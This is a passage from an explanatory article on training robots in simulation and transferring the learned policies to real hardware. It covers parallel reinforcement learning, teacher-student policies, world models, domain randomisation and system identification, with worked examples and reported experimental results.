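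The delivery robot falls in between. It uses the same pavements every day, but the parked cars, bins and people change. A sensible compromise would be to keep the scanned kerbs and walls and swap the movable objects, much as UrbanVerse does with its library. Liu and colleagues didn't test this combination, but their result with the perfect copies suggests that training in a scan should at least include many different routes and arrangements of objects.

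### Cruder physics, better navigation

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Sim2Real* that training robots in a simulated place that looks accurate but has crude physics could produce better navigation than training them with detailed physics.

Researchers trained policies for four-legged robots in more than 1,000 scans of real interiors, using a detailed and a simple simulation of the robot's movement. Once a second, the policy received a depth image and the position of the goal, and chose a speed and a rate of turn. In the detailed simulation, a controller converted each command into torques at the leg joints, and a physics engine computed the contacts 240 times a second. In the simple simulation, the program moved the robot directly to where the command would take it, unless it would hit something there.

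The researchers then ran the policies on a real Spot robot in an office lobby that wasn't in the training scans. The policies trained in the simple simulation succeeded in all 15 runs. Those trained in the detailed simulation succeeded in 40 per cent of runs when the simulator was Habitat and in about two-thirds when it was iGibson.

Part of the reason was speed, since the simple simulation gave the policy 500 million steps of practice in three days, whereas the detailed one gave it 50 million in seven. The other part was overfitting, or learning details of the training world that don't hold elsewhere. On a simulated A1 robot, a policy trained with detailed physics in Habitat succeeded 49.8 per cent of the time there but 22.3 per cent in iGibson, even though both use the same physics engine. We can't tell from this experiment how much each cause contributed, because the policies trained with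 detailed physics also had less practice.

The method relies on a good walking controller, which Spot's manufacturer supplies. Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, tried something similar with NAO, a small two-legged robot. Their simulator treated NAO as a point sliding across a plane, so it didn't model the unsteadiness that sharp changes of direction can cause in a walking robot. Policies trained this way got the real NAO through a maze in only 27 per cent of attempts.

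For choosing a route along a pavement, an accurate layout and plenty of practice may matter more than an exact model of the wheels. Truong and colleagues don't claim that crude physics is enough for learning to walk or handle objects. The delivery robot's braking must still account for realistic friction, either in the simulator or through a controller that engineers have tested on wet leaves.

In October 2023, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for TIAMAT, a programme based on a broader version of this idea (DARPA, 2023). Its theory is that a robot trained in many different crude simulators will adapt to reality faster than one trained in a single realistic simulator, perhaps within a day. The simulators share concepts, such as that a door gives access whatever it looks like. Noorani, Serlin and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Abstraction to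 Reality* that the Air Force plans its missions in a 24-hour window, which is too short for months of training.

According to DARPA's *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies*, the programme has two 18-month phases, the first on transfer between simulators and the second on transfer to real machines. In the final contest, teams will have eight hours to practise with a four-legged robot at a site they don't know in advance. Noorani and colleagues describe this plan but report no results, so the theory remains a hypothesis.

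### Thousands of robots at once

Once a team has its worlds, it can let the robot learn by trial and error in many copies at the same time. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk this way on one graphics processor. Their procedure still resembles current practice:

1. The program places 4,096 copies of the robot on simulated slopes, stairs and rough ground, and gives each a random speed and direction to follow.
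2. Every copy uses the same policy for 24 steps, or about half a second. This yields 98,304 records of what the robot sensed, did and earned.
3. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward each situation should lead to. The difference between the reward an action led to and the critic's estimate is the action's advantage, A.
4. The program adjusts the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
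5. The copies continue with the new policy. Those that have fallen start again.

For step 4, the team used a common algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which raises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the delivery robot brakes near a pushchair and this turns out better than the critic expected. The program gains by making braking up to 20 per cent more likely in that situation, but gains nothing by going further. The limit stops one lucky batch from changing the policy too much.

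The robots also move between levels of difficulty. A robot that walks off the far edge of its patch of stairs starts next time on higher steps, up to 20 centimetres. A robot that covers less than half its target distance goes back to lower ones.

Running in real time, 4,096 robots gain 4,096 hours of experience in an hour, or about 170 days. Rudin and colleagues made 1,500 updates of 98,304 steps each, at 50 steps per simulated second, which comes to about 34 days of walking in under 20 minutes. In real time, the robots would have gained 57 days of experience in 20 minutes, so the speedup came from the number of robots, each of which moved at a little over half its natural speed once the pauses for learning are included.

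Adding robots helps only up to a point. With the total number of steps per update fixed, more robots meant fewer steps each. Learning suffered when each robot contributed less than about half a second of experience per update, presumably because the consequences of a step often come later than that. And 34 days spread over five kinds of terrain contain much less variety than 34 days in a city.

The real ANYmal climbed and descended stairs with the resulting policy, but the team gives no success rate. The team also limited the robot to 0.6 metres a second because the height map it built from its laser scanner was worse than the simulator's.

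Newer work uses more robots and reports clearer results. *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) describes training with 32,768 simulated humanoids on eight graphics processors. Running in real time, they would together gain 3.7 years of experience an hour. In *Continual Humanoid Motion Learning* (2026), a real Unitree G1 humanoid attempted 30 motions, including walking, running and dancing, ten times each and succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time.

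Parallel reinforcement learning is especially suited to walking because the reward is easy to write down, joint sensors produce only a few numbers per step, and physics engines handle rigid legs fairly well. It also suits flying. In 2023, a racing drone trained in simulation, with corrections from real flights, beat human world champions, as He and Xu recount. UrbanVerse and the Spot experiment show that it works for navigation too, but rendering camera images for thousands of robots takes far more computing than reading their joints.

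### A teacher that sees the true state

Many teams avoid some of that work by training two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning, without images, from the simulator's true state, which includes things a real robot can't measure directly, such as the exact position of every object. The student, which is the policy used on the physical robot, learns to copy the teacher from only what the robot's sensors would provide.

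In the usual version, the student controls the simulated robot while it learns. At each moment, the program asks what the teacher would have done in the same state and adjusts the student to maximise the average of

log π_S(a_T | o)

where o is the student's observation, a_T is the teacher's action, and π_S is the probability that the student gives to that action. Because the student is in control, it gets into trouble that the teacher would have avoided, and it learns how the teacher would get out. This fixes the main weakness of recorded demonstrations, which contain few such situations.

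But the student can't copy decisions that depend on information it doesn't have. Suppose one parked van in ten hides a cyclist who is about to ride out. The teacher knows where the cyclist is, so it stops for that van and passes the others at 1.5 metres a second. All ten vans look the same to the student, so if it learns the teacher's average speed, it will pass every van at 1.35 metres a second. Although the teacher slows down only for the van hiding the cyclist, a policy trained on the results of its own actions could learn to slow down at every van.

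Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, measured how much worse a policy can perform when it learns from a teacher. They trained one camera policy to copy a teacher and another directly by reinforcement learning, with the same network design and amount of computing. To make direct training practical, they used an image network already trained on real photographs and left it unchanged. Both policies then controlled a real robot arm, with 20 or 30 attempts per task.

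| Task | Direct training, simulation | Direct training, real arm | Copying a teacher, simulation | Copying a teacher, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 99.7% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Insert a peg with 2 mm clearance | 82.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 23.3% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 99.3% | 76.7% | 93.6% | 30.0% |

The two methods performed similarly in simulation, but on the real arm the student policies, which had copied a teacher, did much worse than the directly trained ones on the two harder tasks. Missing information can't fully explain this, because it would have hurt the student policies in simulation too. The student policies were also more fragile. When Marangola and colleagues changed conditions in the simulator, for example by making objects heavier or shifting the camera, the student policies lost about 42 per cent of their success rate, while the directly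 trained ones lost 14 per cent.

The scores on the real arm are probably a little high for both methods, because the researchers trained each policy three times and reported the version that did best on that arm. The choice of image network also mattered a lot. With a different one, a directly trained policy inserted the peg 73.4 per cent of the time in simulation but 3.3 per cent in reality.

Teachers are still useful despite these results. The G1 humanoid that succeeded in 90 per cent of its motions ran a student policy. Copying a teacher may do less harm when the robot mainly has to track a known movement than when it has to judge millimetre distances from an image. Teams can also combine the methods. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), a student with a depth camera first copies several specialised teachers, then continues with reinforcement learning because copying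 alone would limit it to what the teachers can do.

### Demonstrations made in simulation

Some tasks are hard to learn by trial and error because success is rare at the start. A robot that moves its arm at random will almost never put a cup on a shelf, so it receives little reward to learn from. Imitation avoids this problem. Human demonstrations are expensive to collect, but simulation can generate demonstrations in bulk.

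One way is to recycle a few human demonstrations. MimicGen, one of the systems that He and Xu describe, cuts each demonstration into segments around the objects involved, such as reaching for the cup. When the cup is somewhere else, the program moves the segment along with it. If Gₜ is the position and orientation of the robot's hand at time t, C is that of the original cup and C′ is that of the new one, the new hand path is

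G′ₜ = C′C⁻¹Gₜ

so the hand approaches the new cup exactly as it approached the old one. The simulator then carries out the new path, and the program keeps the attempt only if it succeeds. A policy then learns from the successful attempts by behavioural cloning.

A planning algorithm can also provide the demonstrations. Zhuang and colleagues used A*, a standard method for finding short routes, to generate 20,000 steps of expert navigation in their simulated cities. After training on them, a small open model, QwenVL 2.5 7B, completed 52.5 per cent of individual instructions, such as turning at a junction, up from 16.9 per cent. It completed only 4 per cent of whole routes, even with no obstacles or pedestrians. A route has several instructions, and at 52.5 per cent each, five in a row would succeed about 4 per cent of the time.

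The expert can also be a policy that has already learned the task from the true state. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot arm trained on 80,000 demonstrations from such a policy, with realistic simulated images. With no real training data, it succeeded in 85.4 per cent of real attempts at a peg task, 56.4 per cent at a task with a leg and 15.4 per cent at one with a drawer. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded about 2 per cent of the time on each task.

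That comparison used 800 simulated demonstrations for every real one, so it shows the advantage of quantity but not that a simulated demonstration is as good as a real one. The arm succeeded with the peg on the first try only 22 per cent of the time, and most of its successes took more than one try. In simulation, the same camera policy had done best on the drawer, with 84 per cent, and worse on the peg, with 55.5 per cent, so a team that chose its tasks by simulated score would have picked the wrong one.

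Scans of real places can supply the images for this method. He and Xu describe SplatSim, which draws its training images from Gaussian splats of real scenes. Policies trained on these images succeeded in 86.25 per cent of real attempts on average, compared with 97.5 per cent for policies trained on real data. This 11-point gap is small enough to make scanning attractive where real demonstrations are slow to collect.

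Generated demonstrations suit grasping and assembly, where a reward is hard to design but an expert can show what to do. They also suit large models that follow spoken or written instructions. NVIDIA used simulated routes to teach navigation to GR00T N1.6, its general-purpose model for humanoids. The company reports that the model could then navigate real places that were not in its training data, but gives no success rate.

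### Practising inside a learned world model

A policy can also practise in a world that a neural network predicts. The procedure is much the same whether the network predicts video frames or a few numbers:

1. Engineers record a real robot acting in many situations, including its mistakes.
2. They train the world model on these recordings. They train another network to predict the reward, because a generated picture of a cup on a shelf doesn't come with a score.
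3. Each practice run starts from a recorded observation. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts what follows, and the two repeat this for H steps.
4. The program scores the run and improves the policy, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
5. Engineers try the new policy on the robot, add the recordings to the collection and train the model again.

The number of steps, H, needs care because the model's errors build up. A common solution is to stop early and let a critic estimate the rest, so that the score of a run is

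r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(o_H)

where V(o_H) is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come after the last predicted observation. A short run relies heavily on the critic, and a long one relies on predictions that may have drifted.

Deng and colleagues tested a hybrid of this method on the NAO robot. They recorded 50 real walks and made 200 from them by rotating and shifting the paths. A network then learned to correct the crude simulator by using the history of the walk to predict the robot's real next position and the reward. The history matters because two robots at the same spot and speed may behave differently if one has just turned sharply.

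After practising in the corrected world, the real NAO got through the maze in 73 per cent of attempts, up from 27 per cent. With a correction network that learned only to predict the next position, without the reward, it succeeded in 53 per cent. A policy that learned directly from the recordings, without practising in any simulator, succeeded in 17 per cent. The successful routes were longer than those from the uncorrected simulator, probably because the policy had learned to take corners wider. On a second task, kicking a ball into a goal, success rose from 7 to 56 per cent.

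These results from a physical robot are encouraging, but the network's task was easier than Genie's. It predicted a few numbers, such as position and speed, with a simulator to start from, whereas Genie has to produce every pixel of a street. He and Xu list physical validation of world models among the field's open problems.

Learned models are most appealing for tasks that physics engines handle badly, such as folding cloth and threading rope. He and Xu report that a policy trained in a conventional simulator in 2018 succeeded on a real arm in about 90 per cent of attempts at its easiest cloth task, but only about 40 per cent at diagonal folding. The 3D World Simulator, described earlier, instead learned from recordings how cloth and rope move.

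For walking and flying, a physics engine is usually the better choice because it is much faster. In an hour, a video model that generates one street in real time gives a robot one hour of practice, while Rudin and colleagues' simulator gave more than three months.

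## Preparing the policy for reality by varying and calibrating the simulator

Getting three months of practice in an hour helps a robot only if what it learns also works outside the simulator. Before running the policy on hardware, engineers can make this more likely by varying the simulator, so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact value of friction or motor delay. They can also calibrate the simulator so that its values are close to those of the real machine. The experiments below suggest that most robots need both methods.

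### The highest average over many simulators

Domain randomisation changes what training tries to maximise. The program no longer looks for the policy that does best in one simulator, but for the one that does best on average across many. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, write the objective as

max over θ of E_ξ∼p_φ [ E_π_θ [ R(τ) ] ]

Here ξ is one full set of simulator parameters, such as a friction coefficient and a motor delay. The program draws a new ξ, usually at the start of each episode, from the distribution p_φ, where φ is the set of numbers that define the distribution, such as the ends of each range. The trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and R(τ) is its total discounted reward. The policy π_θ has weights θ. The inner average covers chance events within one simulator, and the outer average covers the different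 simulators. Training adjusts θ, but in the basic method a person chooses φ.

Take the earlier example of the delivery robot braking before a kerb at 1.5 metres a second, and add a motor delay of d seconds. The policy chooses only how far from the kerb to start braking, and the robot needs

1.5d + 1.5²/(2μg)

metres to stop. It earns 10 points for stopping in time, minus 1 point for every 10 centimetres it stops short, and it scores −10 if it goes over the edge. The simulator draws dry paving (μ = 0.8) or wet leaves (μ = 0.2), and a delay of 0.1 or 0.3 seconds, with equal chances.

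| Starts braking at | Dry, 0.1 s | Dry, 0.3 s | Leaves, 0.1 s | Leaves, 0.3 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 9.9 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −5.0 |
| 0.60 m | 6.9 | 9.9 | −10 | −10 | −0.8 |
| 0.73 m | 5.6 | 8.6 | 9.9 | −10 | 3.6 |
| 1.03 m | 2.6 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 6.3 |

A policy trained only on dry paving with quick motors would brake at 30 centimetres and go over the kerb in the other three cases. A policy trained on all four cases brakes at 1.03 metres and never goes over, but on dry paving with quick motors it stops 74 centimetres short and scores 2.6 instead of 9.9.

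If the simulator also includes ice (μ = 0.05), the robot may need 2.74 metres to stop. With a penalty of 10 points for going over the kerb, the best average score still comes from braking at 1.03 metres and going over whenever there is ice, because braking early everywhere would lose more points than it saved. With a penalty of 100 points, the best policy brakes 2.75 metres before every kerb, even on dry paving. This extra caution has no benefit if the robot never works in freezing weather.

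Because training optimises average performance, the policy can do poorly in harder conditions. He and Xu describe EPOpt, which instead optimises for the worst-scoring simulators in the set. In their view, this helps when engineers don't know the target conditions and failure is expensive, but otherwise it lowers performance unnecessarily.

A policy with memory can avoid part of the trade-off. After braking once, it has evidence of how far the robot slides and how long the motors take to respond, so it can brake later at the next kerb if the paving is dry.

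### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Real and simulated experiments show the same trade-off. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested controllers for a four-legged robot in many simulated conditions. Controllers trained without randomisation had a higher peak score, but their score could drop sharply when the robot's inertia differed from the value used in training. Those trained with randomisation scored lower on average, but their scores varied less.

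Chebotar and colleagues varied the position of a cabinet in simulation while a robot arm learned to open its drawer. The arm learned the task when the position had a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. At 10 centimetres, it reached the handle but didn't open the drawer. The policies were small networks trained for only 200 rounds, so a larger network with more practice might have coped with the wider range. In another task, the team varied the sizes of a peg and a hole so widely that the peg couldn't fit in many of the simulated worlds. Practice in such worlds teaches the robot nothing about inserting pegs.

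*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) describes a small experiment on real hardware, in which policies were trained to drive a cart along a track so that a hanging pendulum swings upright. The first policy, trained without varying the simulator, switched the motor from nearly full power in one direction to nearly full power in the other within a twentieth of a second. It broke a plastic wheel in under two seconds.

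Xu and Tran then added a filter to smooth the commands and trained policies with different amounts of randomisation. Only the policy trained with three motor parameters varied by up to 5 per cent swung up the real pendulum. Those trained with no variation, with four parameters varied by 10 per cent, or with every physical parameter varied by 10 per cent failed, although most had worked in simulation. The number of parameters and the width of the ranges changed together, and there was only one policy per setting, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. The results do show that adding variation isn't automatically safe, much as Jakobi and colleagues found in 1995 when they doubled the noise for the Khepera.

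### Random colours for real objects

The best-known early success varied the simulator's appearance. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to find a simple object, such as a cone or a cube, on a table from a single webcam image. All the training images for this task came from a simulator with crude graphics. For each image, the program gave every surface a random colour, gradient or chequer pattern, moved the lights and the camera, and added as many as ten other objects. Tobin and colleagues hoped that, with enough variety, the network would treat a real photograph as another variation.

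On real images, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. This was still accurate enough for grasping. Using two of the best networks, a real robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some in heavy clutter.

Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Accuracy dropped considerably with fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. When the training images contained no other objects, the error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Adding random noise to the images made almost no difference, so the choice of what to vary mattered more than the amount of randomness.

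In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) tested a network trained without visual variation. It estimated the orientation of a simulated cube to within 4 degrees, but was wrong by 129 degrees on real images. Training with variation raised the error in simulation to 6.5 degrees but cut it to 7.8 degrees on real images, and only this network was of any use on the robot.

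Later methods add information about what the real camera sees. RCAN, which He and Xu describe, learns to turn randomised images into one standard simulated style, then does the same to real images. A robot using it grasped objects in 70 per cent of real attempts with no real training data, and in 91 per cent after practising on 5,000 real grasps. In *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation*, Díez and Aznar (2026) combined 45,225 varied simulated images with 4,556 real ones. Their network classified almost 91 per cent of real corridor images correctly, far more than networks trained on either kind alone, and guided a cheap robot along a real corridor.

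A team that can scan the site can also train on Gaussian splats of the real scene, as SplatSim does. Reconstruction has largely replaced the older technique of using generative networks to make simulated images look real, in He and Xu's judgment. Aljalbout and colleagues note that it is also common to use depth readings instead of colour images, because simulators reproduce depth more faithfully.

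### The quadruped that needed a better motor model

In Tan and colleagues' experiments with Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, varying the simulator was not enough. The policy learned a slow walk in their original simulator, but the real robot fell over immediately.

Tan and colleagues compared three sets of trotting controllers: one trained in the original simulator, one in the same simulator with random pushes, and one in an improved simulator with random pushes. They ran the best three controllers from each set three times each on the real robot. All nine did well in simulation, but only those from the improved simulator performed about as well on the robot. The test used random pushes rather than varied simulator parameters, but the team found in other tests that the two had similar effects, so the result probably applies to both.

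The improved simulator had two new parts. The first was a model of the motor:

τ = K I, where I = (V − K q̇)/R

The torque τ is proportional to the current I. The current depends on the voltage V and the resistance R, and it falls as the motor's speed q̇ rises, because a spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply. K is a constant from the motor's data sheet. Even with this model, the real robot often sank to its feet when the simulated one didn't. In a real motor, the torque levels off at high current, so the team replaced the linear relation between current and torque with a nonlinear one.

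The second part was delay. The team sent the motor a brief spike of power and measured the time until a movement showed in the sensor readings. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the motor's own controller and typically 15 to 19 for the computer running the policy. The simulator then delayed the policy's sensor readings by the same amount. The controllers failed on the real robot if either part was missing. With both, Minitaur learned to gallop, reaching 1.18 metres a second in reality and 1.34 in simulation.

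The team chose its ranges only after this, mostly from measurements with a small safety margin. It had weighed the robot's parts but only estimated their inertia, so it varied mass by 20 per cent and inertia by 50 per cent. It varied delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds because the computer's timing fluctuated.

### Estimating the simulator's parameters

System identification is the general name for estimating a simulator's physical parameters from measurements. It usually goes as follows:

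1. Engineers measure what they can directly, such as the mass and size of each part.
2. They send the robot a series of commands and record how it moves.
3. They replay the same commands in the simulator and compare the two motions.
4. They adjust the remaining parameters ξ to reduce the difference, then check the result on recordings that they didn't use for fitting.

Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference the offline replay error. Over T time steps, it is

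(1/T) Σ |sₜ(sim) − sₜ(real)|²

where s is the state, for example the robot's position and speed. Small errors build up during a long replay, especially when the robot is bumping into things, so short recordings are easier to interpret.

One test may not be enough to distinguish between two causes. Suppose the delivery robot needs 59 centimetres to stop from 1.5 metres a second. Dry paving with a delay of 0.3 seconds would explain this, but so would a friction coefficient of 0.26 with a delay of 0.1 seconds. A second test at half the speed would show which is right, because the robot would need 26 centimetres to stop in the first case and 19 in the second.

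Sometimes no set of parameter values will make the simulator match the real robot. Akkaya and colleagues recorded a real robot hand moving freely and found that the joints of a simulated finger bent differently. In the real finger, the joint nearer the palm bends first. The team had to add a tendon and pulleys to the simulated finger before fitting its parameters, and this improved performance significantly.

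### Learning the motor model from data

When a motor is too complicated to model with equations, engineers can train a network to imitate it. They move the robot's joints in many ways and record the commands, the joint movements and the resulting torques. The network learns to predict the torque from recent commands and movements. During policy training, the physics engine still computes the motion of the robot's body and its contact with the ground, but it uses the network's predictions for the motor torques.

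*ANYmal*, the walking robot in the previous section, has motors with springs, so their response time depends on the size of the movement. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) compares three models of these motors. The first assumes that they respond perfectly and at once. The second uses the motor's control code and measured parameters, and engineers spent more than a week tuning it. The third is learned from data. With policies trained on either of the first two models, the real robot's limbs shook violently and it fell before completing a step. Policies trained on the learned model transferred without further training, and the robot could even get up after a fall, as He and Xu recount.

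A learned motor model can be wrong about movements that aren't in its recordings, so one fitted to walking may fail for jumping. Later work applies the same idea to the whole robot. In ASAP, another system in He and Xu's survey, a network learns from real runs how to alter the simulated robot's actions so that its motion matches the real robot's. The team then continued training a humanoid's agile movements in the corrected simulator. The network that corrected the NAO simulator, described in the previous section, is another example of this approach. Engineers are still refining motor models for the fastest robots, as in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026).

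### Fitting the ranges to real runs

System identification normally gives one best value for each parameter. Chebotar and colleagues' method, SimOpt, fits the whole distribution from which the simulator draws its parameters. It looks for the φ that minimises

E_ξ∼p_φ [ D(τ_ξ, τ_real) ]

where D measures how much a simulated run differs from a real one under the same policy. The steps are:

1. Engineers guess an average and a spread for each parameter.
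2. The program trains a policy in simulators drawn from that distribution.
3. The real robot runs the policy three times.
4. The program runs the same policy in 9,600 simulated variants and measures how far each run differs from the real ones.
5. It moves the distribution towards the variants with the smallest differences. A limit on the size of the move keeps the new simulators close to those in which the policy trained.
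6. The program trains again with the new distribution, and the cycle repeats.

In one task, a robot arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. It missed at first, but after two rounds, which took six real runs, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. In another, an arm pushed too hard on a drawer handle and lost its grip. After one round, it opened the drawer in all 20 trials. Engineers didn't have to measure the rope's stiffness or compute a reward on the real robot. But Chebotar and colleagues compared the results only with their own starting ranges, so the results don't show that SimOpt works better than having an expert tune the ranges by hand.

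The individual fitted values may also be wrong. In the peg task, errors in the softness and damping of the robot's joints could partly cancel out, like those in friction and delay in the braking test. The simulator may then match the real robot on this task, but a policy trained in it for another task may learn the wrong behavior.

Several later methods evaluate the ranges by how well the policy performs on the real task. BayRn, for example, searches for the ranges that give the policy the highest reward on the real robot. This requires a score from the real robot, but it avoids effort on details that don't affect the task. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work on a related kind of controller in which choosing simulator parameters for performance worked better than choosing the most likely values. Other methods estimate the ranges from existing recordings, so they don't need further trials on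 the robot.

Language models can also propose the ranges. He and Xu report that DrEureka, which uses a language model to write both the reward and the randomisation settings, matched human designs and taught a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball. They leave open whether this will work for safety-critical choices, and say engineers still set most ranges by trial and error.

### Automatic widening and the Rubik's Cube hand

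Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI let the ranges grow as far as the policy could handle, instead of fitting them to real data. They called this automatic domain randomisation.

Training starts in a single simulator with calibrated values, so each parameter's range has zero width. The program repeatedly picks one parameter, such as the size of the cube, sets it to one end of its current range, and draws the others at random. After enough attempts, it averages the policy's scores. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program moves that end outwards, and if it is below a lower threshold, it moves it back. Simulated gravity eventually ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. Although real gravity doesn't vary, the variety stopped the policy from relying on one exact set of physics.

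The team first tested this on a simpler task in which the hand turns a block to one requested orientation after another. They ran each policy ten times on the real hand. Each attempt ended when the hand had succeeded 50 times, dropped the block or run out of time.

| How the team set the ranges | Training | Average successes, simulation | Average successes, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
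| Automatically, early in training | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatically, same time as by hand | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, longest run | Longer, with more computing | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the two policies that trained for 13.8 days with equal computing power. The one with manually set ranges did slightly better in simulation but far worse on the real hand. The longest run did best, but extra training may account for part of its lead.

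Manually set simulator ranges had worked before. A policy from the team's earlier project averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand in its original setup, but 4.0 when the team ran it again after modifying the hand and its surroundings. Ranges that suit a robot may therefore be too narrow after a repair.

On the Rubik's Cube, the best policy completed sequences of 15 face rotations in 60 per cent of ten attempts, and full scrambles of 26 in 20 per cent. An ordinary program chose the moves, and the policy only carried them out. These attempts used a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. When the policy relied on cameras alone, the rates fell to 20 per cent and zero. The hand could still turn faces while wearing a rubber glove or with some of its fingers tied together, although the team didn't measure how often.

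The policy apparently used its memory to estimate the physics as it went along, without any change to its weights. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about four seconds. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through, it slowed down again. A separate network could also predict from the policy's memory, with over 80 per cent accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Later methods train a separate part of the policy to make these estimates.

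The success of such wide ranges is consistent with the cart and drawer experiments. Akkaya and colleagues started with narrow ranges and widened them only when the policy was ready. They found that training with wide ranges from the start was much slower. Their policy also had a memory and about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A team with one graphics processor and a policy without memory would probably need narrower ranges.

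### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out conditions under which domain randomisation is certain to work. They treat the simulator as a set of possible worlds. One of them behaves exactly like reality, but nobody knows which. They then put a limit on

Gap(π) = V*(real) − V^π(real)

where V* is the reward that the best possible policy would collect in the real world over H steps, and V^π is what the policy from domain randomisation collects there. Unlike the performance gap G defined earlier, this gap is large for a policy that is useless in both worlds.

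If each of the H steps is worth at most one point, the gap can't exceed H. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap grows no faster than (log H)³ if there are finitely many worlds and any two differ clearly in at least one situation. If the worlds are hard to tell apart, or there are infinitely many but they vary smoothly, the gap grows roughly as √H. For 10,000 steps, √H is 100, or 1 per cent of the points available, and for a million steps it is 0.1 per cent. The formulas leave out constants that may be large, so these percentages show only how the loss per step shrinks as H grows.

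The proof fits how the Rubik's Cube policy behaved. A policy with memory can use its early steps to identify which world it is in, then act almost as well as a policy made for that world.

Real robots violate most of the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the real world is in the set, but no friction value will make an engine that models contact at points behave exactly like a soft rubber tyre. It assumes that the parameters stay the same during an episode, but batteries run down and a robot can move from dry paving onto wet leaves. It assumes that training finds the best possible policy, which no practical algorithm guarantees. It also assumes a finite number of states and actions, but as Xu and Tran point out, a motor's voltage can take any value in its range.

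The most serious assumption for a delivery robot is that it can recover from any mistake within a limited time. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. A robot that discovers leaves are slippery by sliding off a kerb may not recover to use what it has learned. The theory is a good argument for giving policies a memory and including the real conditions in the training ranges, but it isn't enough to establish that a particular robot is safe.

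### A working order

Aljalbout and colleagues recommend narrowing the gap first, then training the policy to tolerate what remains, then testing on the robot and adjusting the simulator. Combined with the experiments above, this suggests the following order for the delivery robot:

1. **Match the software.** The simulator should use the same control rate, command filters and safety stops as the robot.
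2. **Measure delay and motor strength.** A spike test takes minutes, and errors here made legged robots fall at once. Mass, size and friction come next.
3. **Replay short recordings.** If no parameter values make the simulator follow the robot, the model itself needs a new part or a learned correction.
4. **Train without variation.** If the robot can't learn the task in one fixed simulator, varying it won't help.
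5. **Find out what matters.** Engineers can change one parameter at a time in simulation and see how much the outcome changes.
6. **Vary the parameters that matter.** Each range should cover the measurement error and the changes expected in use, such as the weight of the groceries, the battery's charge and the weather. It is safer to start narrow and widen the ranges as the policy improves.
7. **Test slowly on the robot, then refit.** Low speeds reduce both the damage from a mistake and the effect of errors in the simulator.

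The symptoms of a wrong choice overlap, so the table gives only the first thing to check.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The robot shakes or keeps overcorrecting | The simulator has too little delay | Repeat the spike test |
| Commands jump between extremes | Training didn't filter or penalise abrupt actions | Plot the commands over time |
| The robot sinks or stalls under load | The simulated motor or battery is too strong | Measure torque at high current and low charge |
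| The robot regularly stops too early or too late | Friction, mass or delay is wrong | Replay braking tests at two speeds |
| The robot works on one pavement and fails on the next | A range is too narrow, or something important doesn't vary | Test the policy in simulation beyond its training ranges |
| The robot creeps, or reaches the goal without finishing the task | The ranges are too wide | Retrain with narrower ranges |
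| The reward never rises during training | Some simulated worlds are impossible, or the ranges start too wide | Try the extreme settings one at a time |
| The simulator replays the motion well, but the policy fails | The simulated sensors are wrong | Compare real and simulated readings from the same spot |
| Performance declines over several weeks | Parts have worn or someone has changed the hardware | Repeat the calibration |

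## Spending limited real-robot time to close the remaining gap

Suppose the delivery robot's makers have it for twenty hours before launch, with someone to supervise it and put it back after each failure. They could spend that time calibrating the simulator, or training the policy further on real data, or testing the policy. Rizvi and Tomar tried to measure part of this trade-off in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026).

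### Ten recordings of a pendulum

The "real robot" in this experiment was a second simulated pendulum, whose mass and length were hidden from the training program. The experiment varied how many recordings of this pendulum the program used to estimate the two values, and how widely training then varied the values around the estimate. Ten policies were trained for each of 25 combinations and scored on the hidden pendulum. The scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

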